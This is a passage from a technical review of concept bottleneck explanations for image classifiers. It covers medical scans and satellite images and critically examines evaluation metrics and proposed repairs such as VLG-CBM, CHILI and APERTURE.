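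The hybrid model of Yuksekgonul and colleagues did no better on the reversed data than the linear classifier (30.6% on x-rays), even though it used KnoBo's concept list. The term it computes directly from the backbone evidently reintroduced the bias.

### Do medical backbones detect concepts better?

Training on medical data helps models diagnose from text prompts. In Yang and colleagues' tests on five x-ray datasets, the original CLIP averaged 28.4%, about the same as guessing (27.8%). BiomedCLIP, trained on 15 million figure-text pairs from scientific articles, reached 39.1%, and MedCLIP reached 54.7%. These scores are for diagnosis and don't measure how well the models detect individual signs.

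Yalavarthi and Ratha tried to evaluate the explanations themselves. Their model lists findings for a chest x-ray and decides whether there is fluid around the lungs. Its decisions were 83.8% accurate, compared with 86.6% for a classifier without explanations. They compared the listed findings with those extracted from the radiologist's report and obtained a ROUGE-L score of 0.31, which they consider good.

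ROUGE-L rewards words that appear in both texts in the same order, so it is a poor measure of whether a finding is correct. "There is a pleural effusion" and "there is no pleural effusion" share four of their five words in order and score 0.80, although they contradict each other. "Fluid surrounds the lung" scores 0 against the first sentence, despite meaning nearly the same thing.

Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*. They compared the AUC for each concept across four models: a standard concept bottleneck model, BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the web dataset LAION-2B, and their own model, MedCBR. They used 1,875 breast ultrasound images, for which a radiologist had labelled 15 concepts, and about 3,500 cropped mammography images with 31 concepts.

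BiomedCLIP detected the concepts better than the standard model, and the web-trained CLIP did better still. The web-trained model was weaker on a few signs specific to the type of scan: echogenicity (how strongly tissue reflects sound) and the shadow or bright area behind a lump in ultrasound, and calcifications in mammography. Harmanani and colleagues suggest that these signs depend on the physics of the scanner and are rare in web images. A model can, however, learn shape and outline from photographs of almost anything.

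So training on medical images and texts has not closed the gap by itself. Size may partly explain the web model's lead, since a smaller version of CLIP was only slightly better than BiomedCLIP at diagnosing the ultrasound images (the AUCs were 0.90 for the smaller CLIP, 0.89 for BiomedCLIP and 0.94 for the large CLIP). BiomedCLIP's training images also come from articles, so a model trained on many ultrasound scans with their reports might do better.

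MedCBR had the highest concept AUC of the four. It starts from the web-trained CLIP and trains on the human concept labels, the diagnosis and a report that a multimodal language model writes for each image. When the language model received only the image, its reports had the right style but were often wrong. Adding a clinical guideline improved their structure without fully correcting the errors. Harmanani and colleagues therefore also gave it the true concept labels, and a radiologist checked the results, so the improvement still depended on expert labels.

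Two methods that don't use expert labels had mixed results in the same study. In diagnosis from breast ultrasound, the Label-Free model had an AUC of only 0.60, while a bottleneck model trained on human labels reached 0.85. AdaCBM, which adds a trainable adapter between CLIP and the concept layer, reached 0.88. On mammography, however, AdaCBM scored lower than the model trained on human labels (0.76 against 0.80). The Label-Free result is consistent with Yuksekgonul and colleagues' warning about CLIP. AdaCBM's results suggest that adapting CLIP to medical images can recover much of the diagnostic performance.

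MedCBR's explanations may not be faithful to its decision even when every listed concept is visible, and its concept scores do not reveal this. MedCBR predicts the diagnosis directly from the image features, alongside the concepts, so the diagnosis does not have to depend on the concepts. A language model then receives the concepts and the diagnosis, and is told to assume the diagnosis is correct when it writes the explanation.

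### Findings described without an image

Medical questions often reveal what kind of abnormality to expect, so a multimodal language model can produce a plausible finding from the text alone. In one of their tests, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose chest x-rays, brain scans, heart traces, tissue slides and photographs of skin, but supplied no images. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" was a common answer, but diseases were more common in total. Frequent diagnoses included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

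This bias matters in practice because an upload can fail without the user noticing. If a photograph of a mole does not upload, the user could still receive a description of an irregular border and a diagnosis of melanoma.

Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest x-rays. On the held-out test questions, it beat every multimodal model they compared and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations of its answers, some of which were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

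The comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, who had not practised on thousands of questions from the same benchmark. But the result shows that a high score and a convincing description of an x-ray are possible without any visual evidence.

An unrelated image can mislead a model as much as a blank one. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) describes a test in which Aya-Vision-32B had to identify "these opacities anterior to the right kidney" in an unrelated image. It answered that they appeared to be calcifications. Given a blank image, it answered that they were not clearly identifiable, but still suggested bowel gas and other possibilities. Neither answer challenged the question's assumption that there were opacities.

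Masking part of a real scan gives more specific results. *CheXthought* (2026) used black pixels to cover the region relevant to a finding in 300 chest x-rays, then recorded how often a model still reported that finding. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking did so in 19.6% of cases overall. It never reported an enlarged heart when the heart was covered, but it still reported fluid around the lungs in 75% of cases and a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in 41.6%.

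Some of these findings may persist for good reasons. Fluid can change how nearby areas look, and a mask drawn around its usual location may leave some of it visible.

Models can also explain a scan fluently while misreading it. Harmanani and colleagues gave models breast images and BI-RADS, the standard guideline for describing breast lesions. A radiologist rated 20 of the explanations. The table compares how well the models detected cancer with the share of named concepts they interpreted correctly under BI-RADS.

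| Model | Scan | Cancers detected | Benign lesions recognised | Concepts interpreted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ultrasound | 30.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mammography | 42.0% | 53.0% | 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | Ultrasound | 35.0% | 85.0% | 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | Mammography | 45.0% | 100% | 100% |
| MedCBR | Ultrasound | 82.5% | 94.3% | 95.4% |
| MedCBR | Mammography | 78.7% | 76.0% | 95.2% |

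MedGemma, a medical model, correctly interpreted every concept it named but missed more than half of the cancers. The interpretation score is the number of correctly interpreted concepts divided by the number the model named. A model that wrongly reports a smooth outline and adds that smooth outlines suggest a benign lump still gets full marks. Harmanani and colleagues suspect that poor visual grounding can make an explanation more coherent, because the model can name concepts that fit together and leave out ambiguous details in the image.

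### What does setting a concept score to zero test?

Some medical studies call an explanation faithful after testing only its effect on the diagnosis. Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, set every concept score above a threshold to zero and measured how well the model still diagnosed disease. They repeated this with different thresholds on two datasets of skin images, one of breast ultrasounds and one of lung scans. Performance generally fell as they lowered the threshold and removed more scores, until the AUC was 0.5, which is chance level. They conclude that the model relies heavily on its concept scores and that its explanations are faithful.

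The experiment supports the claim about the decision. But when every input to the final layer is zero, the model gives the same output for every image, so all pairs tie and the AUC must be 0.5. This would happen even if the bottleneck's concepts were random strings. The partial falls in AUC at higher thresholds are more informative, since they show how much the diagnosis depends on the strongest scores.

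None of this tests faithfulness to the image. Suppose clinicians often place a ruler beside suspicious moles, and the score for "blue-whitish veil" depends on the ruler. Setting that score to zero would change the diagnosis just as much as if the score depended on a real veil. Only a removal test on the photograph could distinguish the two cases.

Wang and colleagues also compared the concept scores with expert labels, which is more relevant here. On Derm7pt, a dataset of skin lesions with seven labelled signs, the average concept AUC was 83.86%, according to the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives 93.96%, but the table lists that figure as the AUC for diagnosis.

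Even 0.84 may partly reflect the diagnosis, because signs such as the veil are more common in melanomas than in harmless moles. Testing within each diagnosis would show how much of the 0.84 remains.

The model also uses "unknown concepts", extra scores that it learns without labels or names to improve its diagnoses. Wang and colleagues generally got the best results with as many unknown concepts as classes. In an explanation of a skin lesion, they call these concepts C1 and C2. Setting their scores to zero can show that they affect the diagnosis, but a dermatologist cannot check whether C1 is visible in the image, because nobody has said what it means.

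## What goes wrong with concept explanations of satellite images?

Satellite images are taken from almost directly overhead, so they show roofs, treetops and shadows, but few of the walls, signs and doorways that people use to recognise places from the ground. Most written descriptions of places are from ground level. A concept set based on text can therefore include features that a satellite image doesn't show, or shows as only a pixel or two.

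Telling a language model that the images are taken from above doesn't fully stop it from listing concepts that are hard to see in them. Hua, Zhu and Li (2024), in *PCINet*, asked GPT-3.5 for ten keywords describing a soccer field seen from directly above. It listed white boundary lines but also "corner flags". From above, a corner flag is the end of a thin pole and a strip of cloth, which would fill about one pixel in their images, where each pixel is 0.3 to 0.6 metres wide.

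PCINet's final layer also receives a comparison between the image and typical examples of each scene, so it can recognise a soccer field even if the concept scores are wrong. Hua and colleagues report better performance, but they give no figures and don't test whether the concepts are visible.

In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to score 100 concepts on EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use. A linear model using an average of five concepts per class reached 83.0% accuracy. Its evidence for the class "Sea & Lake" included "streetlights and road signs", and its evidence for "Forest" included "forest floor with undergrowth and fallen leaves". One EuroSAT pixel covers about ten metres of ground, so streetlights and leaves are far too small to see. Treetops would hide most of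 the forest floor at any resolution.

Their own model replaces each linear weight with a curve and reached 86.4%. It dropped the streetlights but kept the forest floor, and also used swimming and boating as evidence for "Forest". Bénard and colleagues suggest that CLIP associates the blue-green colour of forests with water. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method discards a concept whose score adds no information about the class beyond the other scores. The method can still keep "forest floor", because its score can help identify forests whatever that score depends on.

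For xView, where some cars cover only a few pixels, Bénard and colleagues wrote concepts that suit the images better. They scored object concepts on a tight crop and background concepts on a crop ten times as wide and high. For one car, the two strongest positive concepts were a road and a "white blurry shape on darker background". That description is vague, but a reader can check it against the pixels and tell which part of the explanation is context.

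### How small is a chimney?

The most detailed study of parts in satellite images is by Mondal, Batra and Mall (2026), in *APERTURE*. Their images are 4,096 pixels wide and cover about 4 square kilometres, so each pixel spans about half a metre. They resize each image to a width of 224 pixels before a model receives it, so each pixel then spans about 9 metres.

In the paper's example of a coal power plant, a chimney 256 pixels wide shrinks to 14 pixels. But 256 pixels is about 128 metres, and the paper's own descriptions give a chimney base of 15 to 30 metres, so the 256 pixels must include the shadow or the surroundings. The next table compares the sizes on the whole tile with those on a crop 512 pixels wide, the scale the paper assigns to chimneys at Indian coal plants.

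| Feature | Size on the ground | Original pixels | Whole tile at 224 pixels | 512-pixel crop at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimney base | 15–30 m | 30–60 | 2–3 | 13–26 |
| Length of chimney's shadow | 150–300 m | 300–600 | 16–33 | 131–262 |
| Chimney with surroundings | 128 m | 256 | 14 | 112 |
| Coal yard | about 1 km | 2,048 | 112 | does not fit |

The chimney covers only two or three pixels in the whole tile, and its shadow is the best evidence for it. The chimney is large enough to recognise in the crop, but the crop may cut off a long shadow.

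The scale also varies between sites, although every prompt contains the phrase "about 2 km across". If the images use the standard web-map projection, a tile at this zoom level is about 2.4 km across at the southern tip of India and 1.6 km at the northern border of the United States.

### Do remote-sensing models recognise classes but not parts?

CLIP's developers described it as quite weak at classifying satellite images, but its scores still contain a lot of information about the class. With ten concepts per class, Bénard and colleagues' linear model reached 89.7% on EuroSAT and 88.3% on RESISC45, a set of overhead images with 45 classes. The RESISC45 concepts came from *Language in a Bottle*. As with other kinds of image, this accuracy does not show that CLIP detected the parts that the concepts name.

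Mondal and colleagues claim that image-text models trained specifically on satellite images recognise classes but not concepts, because their training resembles CLIP's. They cite two such models but don't test either, and all the multimodal language models they test are general-purpose. The claim is plausible, but their experiments provide no evidence for it.

Training on satellite images could help or hurt, depending on the data. A model could learn about parts from captions that list tanks and chimneys, but captions that name only the site would teach it about sites. One of the two cited models learns by matching satellite images to ground photographs of the same places. This could lead it to score "streetlights" highly when only the ground photograph shows them.

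Their new dataset, SiFC, can't settle the question either. It covers 800 industrial sites in India, the United States and China, in six classes such as oil refineries and sewage treatment plants. People reviewed a list of parts for each class, but the dataset doesn't record which parts are visible in each image. To compare CLIP with a remote-sensing model within a class, someone would first have to mark, for example, which images of coal plants show a cooling tower.

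### Token probabilities as concept scores

Mondal and colleagues' method, Aperture, replaces CLIP with a multimodal language model, usually Gemma 4 31B, and needs no training on labelled satellite images. Gemini 3.1 Pro first describes what each part looks like, where it usually stands and what it resembles. Gemma then answers a yes/no question about whether the part is visible.

A plain yes or no would treat weak and strong evidence alike. Asking Gemma for its confidence hardly helped. Across 35,200 answers, it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 in 98.7% of cases, and the average was almost the same for parts it called present (0.934) and absent (0.933). Aperture instead uses the numbers from which the model computes the probability of its next word. If *z*₁ is the number for "yes" and *z*₀ the number for "no", the concept score is

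*p* = exp(*z*₁/*τ*) / [exp(*z*₁/*τ*) + exp(*z*₀/*τ*)],

where the temperature *τ* is 30. Suppose "yes" leads "no" by 6 for one part and by 12 for another. With a temperature of 1, both scores would be above 0.99 and hard to tell apart. At 30, they are 0.55 and 0.60. This keeps the difference, but a reader shouldn't interpret 0.55 as a 55% chance that the part is visible.

On SiFC, replacing Gemma's stated confidence with these scores raised macro-F1 from 75.9% to 78.6% on whole tiles. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. But with Qwen3.5, stated confidence did slightly better (63.2% against 61.8%). Mondal and colleagues say that token probabilities are better calibrated than stated confidence. Checking this for concept scores would require labels for the visible parts in each image, because better class predictions don't show that a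 score of 0.6 means the same thing for every part.

The wording of the questions also makes the scores harder to interpret. Aperture adapts each description to a class. The description for a coal plant places the cooling tower "beside boiler buildings and coal stockpiles", while the one for a nuclear plant places it beside a domed building. One image can therefore have two different scores for "cooling tower", and each may depend on the neighbouring buildings as well as the tower.

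The template for whole tiles includes the class name, because the question is whether the image shows a part "of the kind found at" a certain type of site. As with Menon and Vondrick's prompts, a model that recognises the class could therefore answer yes for every part. The question for close-up crops leaves out the class name.

### Searching by quadrants

To examine small parts more closely, Aperture assigns each part a "home scale", a crop between 256 and 4,096 pixels wide. It finds the crop as follows:

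1. Gemma receives the whole tile, divided into four quadrants, and picks the one most likely to contain the part.
2. Aperture enlarges that quadrant, and Gemma chooses again among its four quarters.
3. When the crop reaches the home scale, Gemma answers whether the part is visible.

Examining every region down to 256 pixels would take 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 evaluations per part. The search takes only five, but it can't recover from a wrong choice. A chimney with a home scale of 512 pixels needs three choices. If each were right 80% of the time, the search would reach the correct crop 51% of the time. Gemma must pick a quadrant even when the part is absent, because it is prompted to assume that the part is in the picture.

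The fixed grid can split a part across cells even if every choice is right. If a chimney and its surroundings fill a square 256 pixels wide at a random position, the square fits entirely inside one 512-pixel-wide cell only a quarter of the time.

Aperture then combines the whole-tile score *s*_G with the crop score *s*_H,

*c* = 0.75 *s*_G + 0.25 *s*_H,

and averages *c* over the parts of each class, as Menon and Vondrick do. Three quarters of a chimney's score therefore come from the view in which it covers two or three pixels. If the whole tile gives 0.6 and the crop gives 0.3, the combined score is 0.525. An explanation that lists every part scored above 0.5 would include the chimney, although the closer view suggests that it isn't there.

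### Comparison with other models

The next table shows macro-F1 on SiFC and on 400 images of facilities from fMoW, another satellite dataset. LaZSL uses CLIP to match descriptions to random crops. *Language in a Bottle* and VLG-CBM are trained concept bottleneck models, tested on a country that was not in their training data.

| Method | India | USA | China | All SiFC | All fMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
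| CLIP, class names | 53.0% | 67.2% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 65.9% |
| CLIP, Menon and Vondrick's method | 59.4% | 66.6% | 57.7% | 66.4% | 62.7% |
| LaZSL | 69.4% | 72.8% | 58.8% | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| *Language in a Bottle* | 66.7% | 63.0% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 65.1% |
| VLG-CBM | 71.9% | 64.0% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 71.6% |
| Gemma, class names | 60.6% | 68.0% | 62.9% | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| Aperture | 72.4% | 75.5% | 79.6% | 80.2% | 76.6% |

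Aperture beat LaZSL, the best of the CLIP-based methods on SiFC, by more than ten points. Part of this lead comes from the language model, since Gemma given only class names did slightly better than LaZSL. When Mondal and colleagues replaced Gemma with GLM-4.6V or Qwen3.5, Aperture reached only about 66.6%, below LaZSL. With Gemini 3.1 Pro it reached 95.7%, but Gemini given only class names reached 90.1%. Using concepts improved the pooled result with all four language models, by 5.6 to 18.3 points on SiFC.

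Mondal and colleagues also trained a linear layer on Gemma's whole-tile concept scores. Whether it did better than simply averaging those scores, which gave 78.6%, depended on where the training labels came from. The layer reached 84.5% with labels from the same country, but 68.2% when the labels came only from the other two countries.

So the layer learned patterns that did not transfer. Leakage could explain this, but so could the different mix of classes in each country. Power plants make up 48% of the Indian sites and 14% of the American ones, and training can bias a layer toward the class proportions in its training data.

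### Descriptions that differ by country

Aperture's questions also differ by country. Gemini describes chimneys at coal plants as concrete-grey in India, white or grey with a dense white plume in China, and light grey in the United States, with a plume if the unit is still active. Mondal and colleagues note that these differences come from the language model, not from measurements. The descriptions may be right on average, but the Chinese one can mislead when a plant is idle and has no plume.

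On whole tiles, descriptions adapted to the class and country reached 78.6%, compared with 70.8% for 44 general descriptions shared by all classes. The gain was 13 points in China, nearly 9 in India and 3 in the United States. The adapted descriptions varied by both class and country, so the comparison doesn't show how much the country details helped. Basing the descriptions on documents from each country gave no improvement (77.5%).

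The results for individual countries are also uncertain because some classes are small. India has only seven nuclear plants and eight liquefied natural gas (LNG) terminals, yet these 15 sites determine a third of its macro-F1.

### Why do close-up crops do worse than the whole tile?

Aperture had a macro-F1 of 55.1% when it used only the crops and 78.6% when it used only the whole tile. This is surprising if small parts are the main evidence, because the crops show those parts much more clearly. Either the search often chooses the wrong crop, or the whole-tile scores depend heavily on context.

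Mondal and colleagues tested a wider search that follows several branches at once. The table compares one branch with three.

| Country | Whole tile | Crops, one branch | Crops, three branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 69.4% | 41.7% | 53.0% |
| USA | 74.8% | 66.1% | 76.4% |
| China | 77.1% | 45.6% | 53.3% |
| All | 78.6% | 55.1% | 64.1% |

The wider search recovered 9 of the 23.5 points, so wrong crops account for more than a third of the gap. Crops did slightly better than the whole tile in the United States, but a gap of 24 points remained in China. Following four branches gave 63.1% overall, so widening the search further would probably not close the gap.

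Context probably explains much of the rest. Chimneys stand at power plants, steelworks and refineries, so even a perfect chimney score can't distinguish them. The whole tile also shows features such as the site's layout, a coastline or a row of tanks, which the model can use to recognise the class. These features may be good evidence for the class without showing that a chimney is visible. The class name in the whole-tile question could also widen the gap. Asking the same question about tiles and crops, without the class name, would separate the effect of the wording from that of the view.

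Mondal and colleagues also tried crops of a fixed size. Macro-F1 was 54.9% with crops 2,048 pixels wide, 51.1% with 1,024 and 40.6% with 512. The drop fits the idea that context matters, but smaller crops may also cut more parts in two. Mondal and colleagues don't explain how they combined the answers from these crops, which makes the result harder to interpret.

The lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the crop scores are less faithful to the image. A score based only on a visible chimney could be less useful for classification than one that also depends on the surrounding site. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that close-up evidence should ideally be enough for part-based explanations, but that Aperture still needs the whole tile to perform well.

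### What did removing parts show?

Mondal and colleagues also tested whether Aperture responds when parts of an image are removed. They took 90 images, 15 from each class, and painted out three parts of each, one after another. In images of coal plants, for example, they removed the chimney, then the cooling tower and then the coal stockpile. The table shows the average fall in the score for the correct class.

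| Method | One part removed | Two parts removed | Three parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Concepts on the whole tile | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Concepts on crops | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Aperture (both combined) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.43 |

They conclude that Aperture is more sensitive to removed evidence than a classifier that uses only class names. That is true after two or three removals. After one removal, the crop score fell most, but the combined score fell by only 0.04, barely more than the score based on class names (0.03). These figures are averages, and the drops varied widely between classes. Removing one part lowered the crop score by 0.19 for sewage plants but by only 0.01 for refineries, where the part was a jetty.

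The main problem is that the test reports only class scores, so we can't tell whether the score for "chimney" fell when the chimney disappeared. A class score is an average over many parts, so the same fall can have different causes. With ten parts, a fall of 0.10 could mean that the chimney's score dropped from 1 to 0 while the others stayed the same, as it should. It could also mean that all ten scores fell by 0.10 because the model became less sure that the site was a coal plant, in which case "chimney" would remain in the explanation. Reporting the chimney's own score would distinguish the two cases, but the edit would also have to erase the chimney's shadow, because the question includes an instruction to look for it.

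Averaging only the concepts that scored above 0.5 on the original image could also exaggerate the effect. Some of these scores were probably high by chance, so almost any edit would tend to lower them. Mondal and colleagues don't describe a control edit, such as painting out a car park.

Two other details make the size of the falls hard to interpret. After three removals, the combined score fell less than either of its components. A weighted average over the same concepts could not do this, so each method may have kept a different set of concepts. The original scores for coal plants were also about 0.97 or higher. At a temperature of 30, the raw score for "yes" would have to exceed the one for "no" by more than 100, so this test may have used a different scale.

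A separate experiment changed the descriptions instead of the images. At 100 brick kilns that had switched to a cleaner "zigzag" design, adding details of that design to the descriptions raised the conversion score from 0.343 to 0.727. This shows that users can update the concepts without retraining. But the longer descriptions might also raise the score of kilns that had not switched, so the experiment needed to include those kilns for comparison.

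## Which repairs tie concepts more closely to the image, and what do they cost?

Proposed repairs change different parts of the procedure. VLG-CBM takes its concept labels from an object detector instead of CLIP. CHILI keeps CLIP but gives more weight to the parts of the network that respond to the object. Another method adds human concept labels for a few images per class. Others find concepts in the images themselves, or in the features of a trained network, and name them afterwards. Most published results report class accuracy, which is a poor measure of concept accuracy, so the few results on concept scores matter most here.

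### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM treats a concept as visible only if a detector can draw a box around it. Srivastava and colleagues create the training labels as follows:

1. A language model lists candidate concepts for each class.
2. For each training image, Grounding DINO searches for the concepts on the list for that image's class and returns boxes, each with a confidence value.
3. The method discards boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less. A concept counts as present in an image if at least one of its boxes remains.
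4. If a concept has no box in any training image, the method deletes it from the concept set.

A layer on top of the backbone then learns to predict these labels. Some of its training images are crops of a single box, labelled only with that box's concept. Cropping should make the layer more likely to use the part itself, but its only reported effect is on bird classification, where it made little difference (75.8% with a fifth of the images cropped, 75.7% with none).

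The last step should remove phrases like "loud music", which Srivastava and colleagues found among the Label-Free model's concepts. But one false box anywhere in the training data will keep a phrase, and 0.15 is a low threshold.

Srivastava and colleagues also compared the detector's labels with the human labels for birds. At their threshold, recall was 97% and precision 72%, so 28% of the "present" labels disagreed with the human labels. Debole and colleagues measured a precision of 97% for the same detector, but their human labels probably described each species as a whole. If Srivastava and colleagues used labels for individual photographs, many of the additional errors could be for parts that the species has but the photograph doesn't show.

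Raising the detector's confidence threshold from 0.10 to 0.20 left precision at about 71% but lowered recall from 99% to 87%. The removed boxes were therefore correct about as often as the remaining ones, so in this range the detector's confidence poorly predicts whether a concept is present.

Srivastava and colleagues argue that the false labels do little harm, because the images with the highest scores for a concept usually show it. But they looked at only the top five images for each concept, which are likely to be the easiest.

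### What happens when the detector doesn't know the class?

The second step uses the class of each training image, which causes a more serious problem. Suppose "yellow belly" is on the list for species A but not for species B, although both have one. The detector never checks photographs of species B for a yellow belly, so they are all labeled "absent", even when the belly is visible. If the detector also returns a box for "yellow belly" in nearly every photograph of species A, the concept label is almost the same as the species label.

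In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced VLG-CBM's bird concepts with "bird" followed by random words, such as "bird pizza", and left the rest of the method unchanged. They measured explanation length by the number of contributing concepts (NCC), the average number of concepts that account for 95% of the total contribution to a class, ignoring signs. With the random phrases, VLG-CBM was about as accurate as the network without a bottleneck (77%) at an NCC of only 1.5.

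This confirms that the class lists alone can produce high accuracy, even with very short explanations, and that meaningless phrases can meet the box requirement. De Santis and colleagues added the prefix to make the detector more likely to draw some boxes.

They then had the detector look for every concept in every image. Removing the class information in this way lowered accuracy by several points, to 69.1% of birds classified correctly at an NCC of 5. Against the detector's own labels on test images, this version's concept scores had an average AUC of only 0.62, and 0.46 for the worst tenth of concepts. Without the class information, the layer could barely learn to reproduce the detector's labels.

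Searching for every concept in every image also takes a lot of compute. De Santis and colleagues estimate about 300 GPU-days for ImageNet. Even with that search, the labels can be no more accurate than the detector, which failed on the geometric shapes in Elements.

### Splitting the CLIP score

Kazmierczak and colleagues propose CHILI as a way to reduce the concept hallucinations they found in CLIP. It applies to versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer. Such an encoder divides the image into patches and processes them in layers, each with several attention heads. A head combines information from different patches. Because the final image vector is a sum, the CLIP score for an image *I* and a text *T* is also a sum,

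*S(I, T)* = Σ *A*ᵢₗₕ(*T*) + *ε*, summed over patches *i*, layers *l* and heads *h*,

where *A*ᵢₗₕ(*T*) is the dot product of the text vector with what head *h* in layer *l* contributes from patch *i*. The remainder *ε* contains the contributions that don't come directly from attention heads.

For each head, the values of *A* form a map over the image. CHILI first smooths this map with a median filter, which removes isolated patches with extreme values. Earlier research found that such patches tend to store information about the whole image. It then compares the map with human-drawn outlines of concepts and gives the head a weight,

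*w*ₗₕ = average of 1 − exp(−*α* · IoU),

where IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap between the outline and the area where the map is above its mean, divided by their combined area. The constant *α* controls how quickly the weight rises with overlap. The new concept score adds up the smoothed maps, each multiplied by its head's weight.

In the toy model of the yellow belly, suppose one head supplies the class term and has a weight of 0.1, while another supplies the evidence term and has a weight of 0.8.

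| Photograph | CLIP score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Species A, belly in view | 0.24 + 0.03 = 0.27 | 0.024 + 0.024 = 0.048 |
| Species A, from behind | 0.24 + 0.00 = 0.24 | 0.024 + 0.000 = 0.024 |
| Species B, belly in view | 0.17 + 0.03 = 0.20 | 0.017 + 0.024 = 0.041 |
| Species B, from behind | 0.17 + 0.00 = 0.17 | 0.017 + 0.000 = 0.017 |

No threshold on the CLIP score could classify all four photographs correctly, but a threshold of 0.03 on the new score does. This improvement depends on the two terms coming from different heads. If one head responds to both bellies and the species, a single weight cannot separate the two responses. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that assuming each head has one role is a simplification.

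The weights also stay the same for every image. CHILI gives more weight to heads whose maps overlapped with the outlines in the training images, but it still counts what those heads contribute from every patch of a new photograph, not just the patches showing the belly. When the belly is out of view, these heads can respond to something else.

The next table shows CHILI's within-class AUC and its class accuracy in a concept bottleneck model. LTC (locate-then-correct) is an earlier method that identifies the heads responsible for errors.

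| Dataset | AUC: CLIP | AUC: LTC | AUC: CHILI | Class accuracy: CLIP | Class accuracy: CHILI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 0.550 | 0.555 | 0.587 | 74.67% | 74.34% |
| ImageNet | 0.495 | 0.566 | 0.596 | 73.55% | 72.80% |
| Birds | 0.485 | 0.532 | 0.533 | 65.05% | 64.90% |

The AUC improved on all three datasets, and class accuracy fell by less than a point. But even with the best AUC, 0.596, an image showing the part scores higher than one of the same class without it only about 60% of the time, so the score is far from reliable for a single photograph.

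CHILI's maps also improved only slightly. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used them to outline concepts in ImageNet images, average IoU rose from 46.2% to 47.7%, and from 57.1% to 60.2% for whole objects.

They suggest that accuracy on birds hardly changed because those decisions depend mostly on signals from the object itself. That may be right, but a trained linear layer can recover class information from almost any large set of scores, so we can't tell from the stable accuracy which signals the model uses.

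CHILI doesn't retrain CLIP, but it needs an outline of one concept for each training image. This is its main practical drawback, because few datasets have such outlines.

### A few human labels

Selvaraj and colleagues correct CLIP's scores with a small number of human concept labels. They add a learned correction to the similarities,

*C(x)* = CLIP similarities + *W* *f(x)*,

where *f(x)* is the average of the image encoder's patch features, after normalisation, and *W* is a trained matrix with one set of weights per concept. The table shows concept and class accuracy before and after the correction.

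| Dataset | Labelled images per class | Concepts: before | Concepts: after | Classes: before | Classes: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 9 | 24.4% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 81.5% |
| RIVAL | 8 | 58.9% | 77.5% | 95.6% | 98.5% |
| AwA2 | 10 | 49.0% | 81.1% | 90.1% | 93.2% |

These are the largest improvements in concept scores of any repair here, and class accuracy rose too. For the bird whose parts CLIP had scored as almost all orange, the top eight concepts now included a black wing and a black nape as well as an orange breast.

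The bird dataset still needs a lot of labelling. Nine images per species comes to 1,800 images, or 30% of the training set. If annotators mark all 312 attributes in each image, they make more than half a million judgements. The other two datasets needed a much smaller share, 0.1% for RIVAL and 1.4% for AwA2.

The way Selvaraj and colleagues extend these labels to the other images could work against faithfulness to the image. They train on pairs of images *i* and *j* from the same class, with the loss

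−log [exp(sim(*C*ᵢ, *C*ⱼ) / *τ*) / Σ exp(sim(*C*ᵢ, *C*ₘ) / *τ*)], summed over the other images *m* in the batch,

where sim is the cosine similarity between two lists of concept scores. The loss is lowest when images of one class have similar scores and images of different classes do not. If one photograph shows a bird's yellow belly and another shows the same species from behind, the loss pushes their scores for "yellow belly" together.

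Selvaraj and colleagues report that the spread of scores within a species fell from 0.19 to 0.08, and count this as an improvement. It may be one if the scores were noisy, but the model could also have become less sensitive to what individual photographs show. A within-class test would distinguish these explanations. One could also change the loss to pull two labelled images together only if annotators marked the same concepts in both.

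Human concepts may also be too coarse to separate similar classes. The model misclassified 27 of 30 California gulls, 13 of them as western gulls, which have almost the same attributes. Selvaraj and colleagues added 128 concepts from *Language in a Bottle* for four easily confused species, which reduced the errors on California gulls to 14. But the new concepts bring back uncorrected CLIP scores, which the method was meant to repair. They also chose the species using errors on the test set, so the gain may be smaller on new images.

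The method seems promising for specialised images. Selvaraj and colleagues tested it on 31 attributes of the shape and structure of white blood cells, using a version of CLIP trained on pathology images. With half of the available labels, the method raised attribute accuracy from 42.6% to 64.2%, close to the 66.1% of a model that predicts the attributes directly from image features.

The Shapes3D result in *Concepts Worth Having* suggests that simple concepts may need far fewer labels, but it is unclear whether this would hold for small parts of birds.

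### Concepts cut from the images

Instead of starting from a list of words, Knab, Prasse and colleagues (2024) start from pieces of the training images in *Aligning Visual and Semantic Interpretability through Visually Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method, GCBM (later renamed DCBM), works as follows:

1. A segmentation or detection model cuts 50 training images per class into regions.
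2. CLIP's image encoder turns each region into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, usually into 2,048 clusters.
3. Each cluster becomes a concept, represented by a typical region.
4. A new image's score for the concept is the projection of its CLIP vector onto the concept's vector, as in Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models.
5. A linear layer predicts the class from the scores.

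Every concept is therefore a piece of a real image, which rules out concepts such as "good acoustics" from the start. But the score in step 4 uses the vector for the whole new image and doesn't require the image to contain a matching region.

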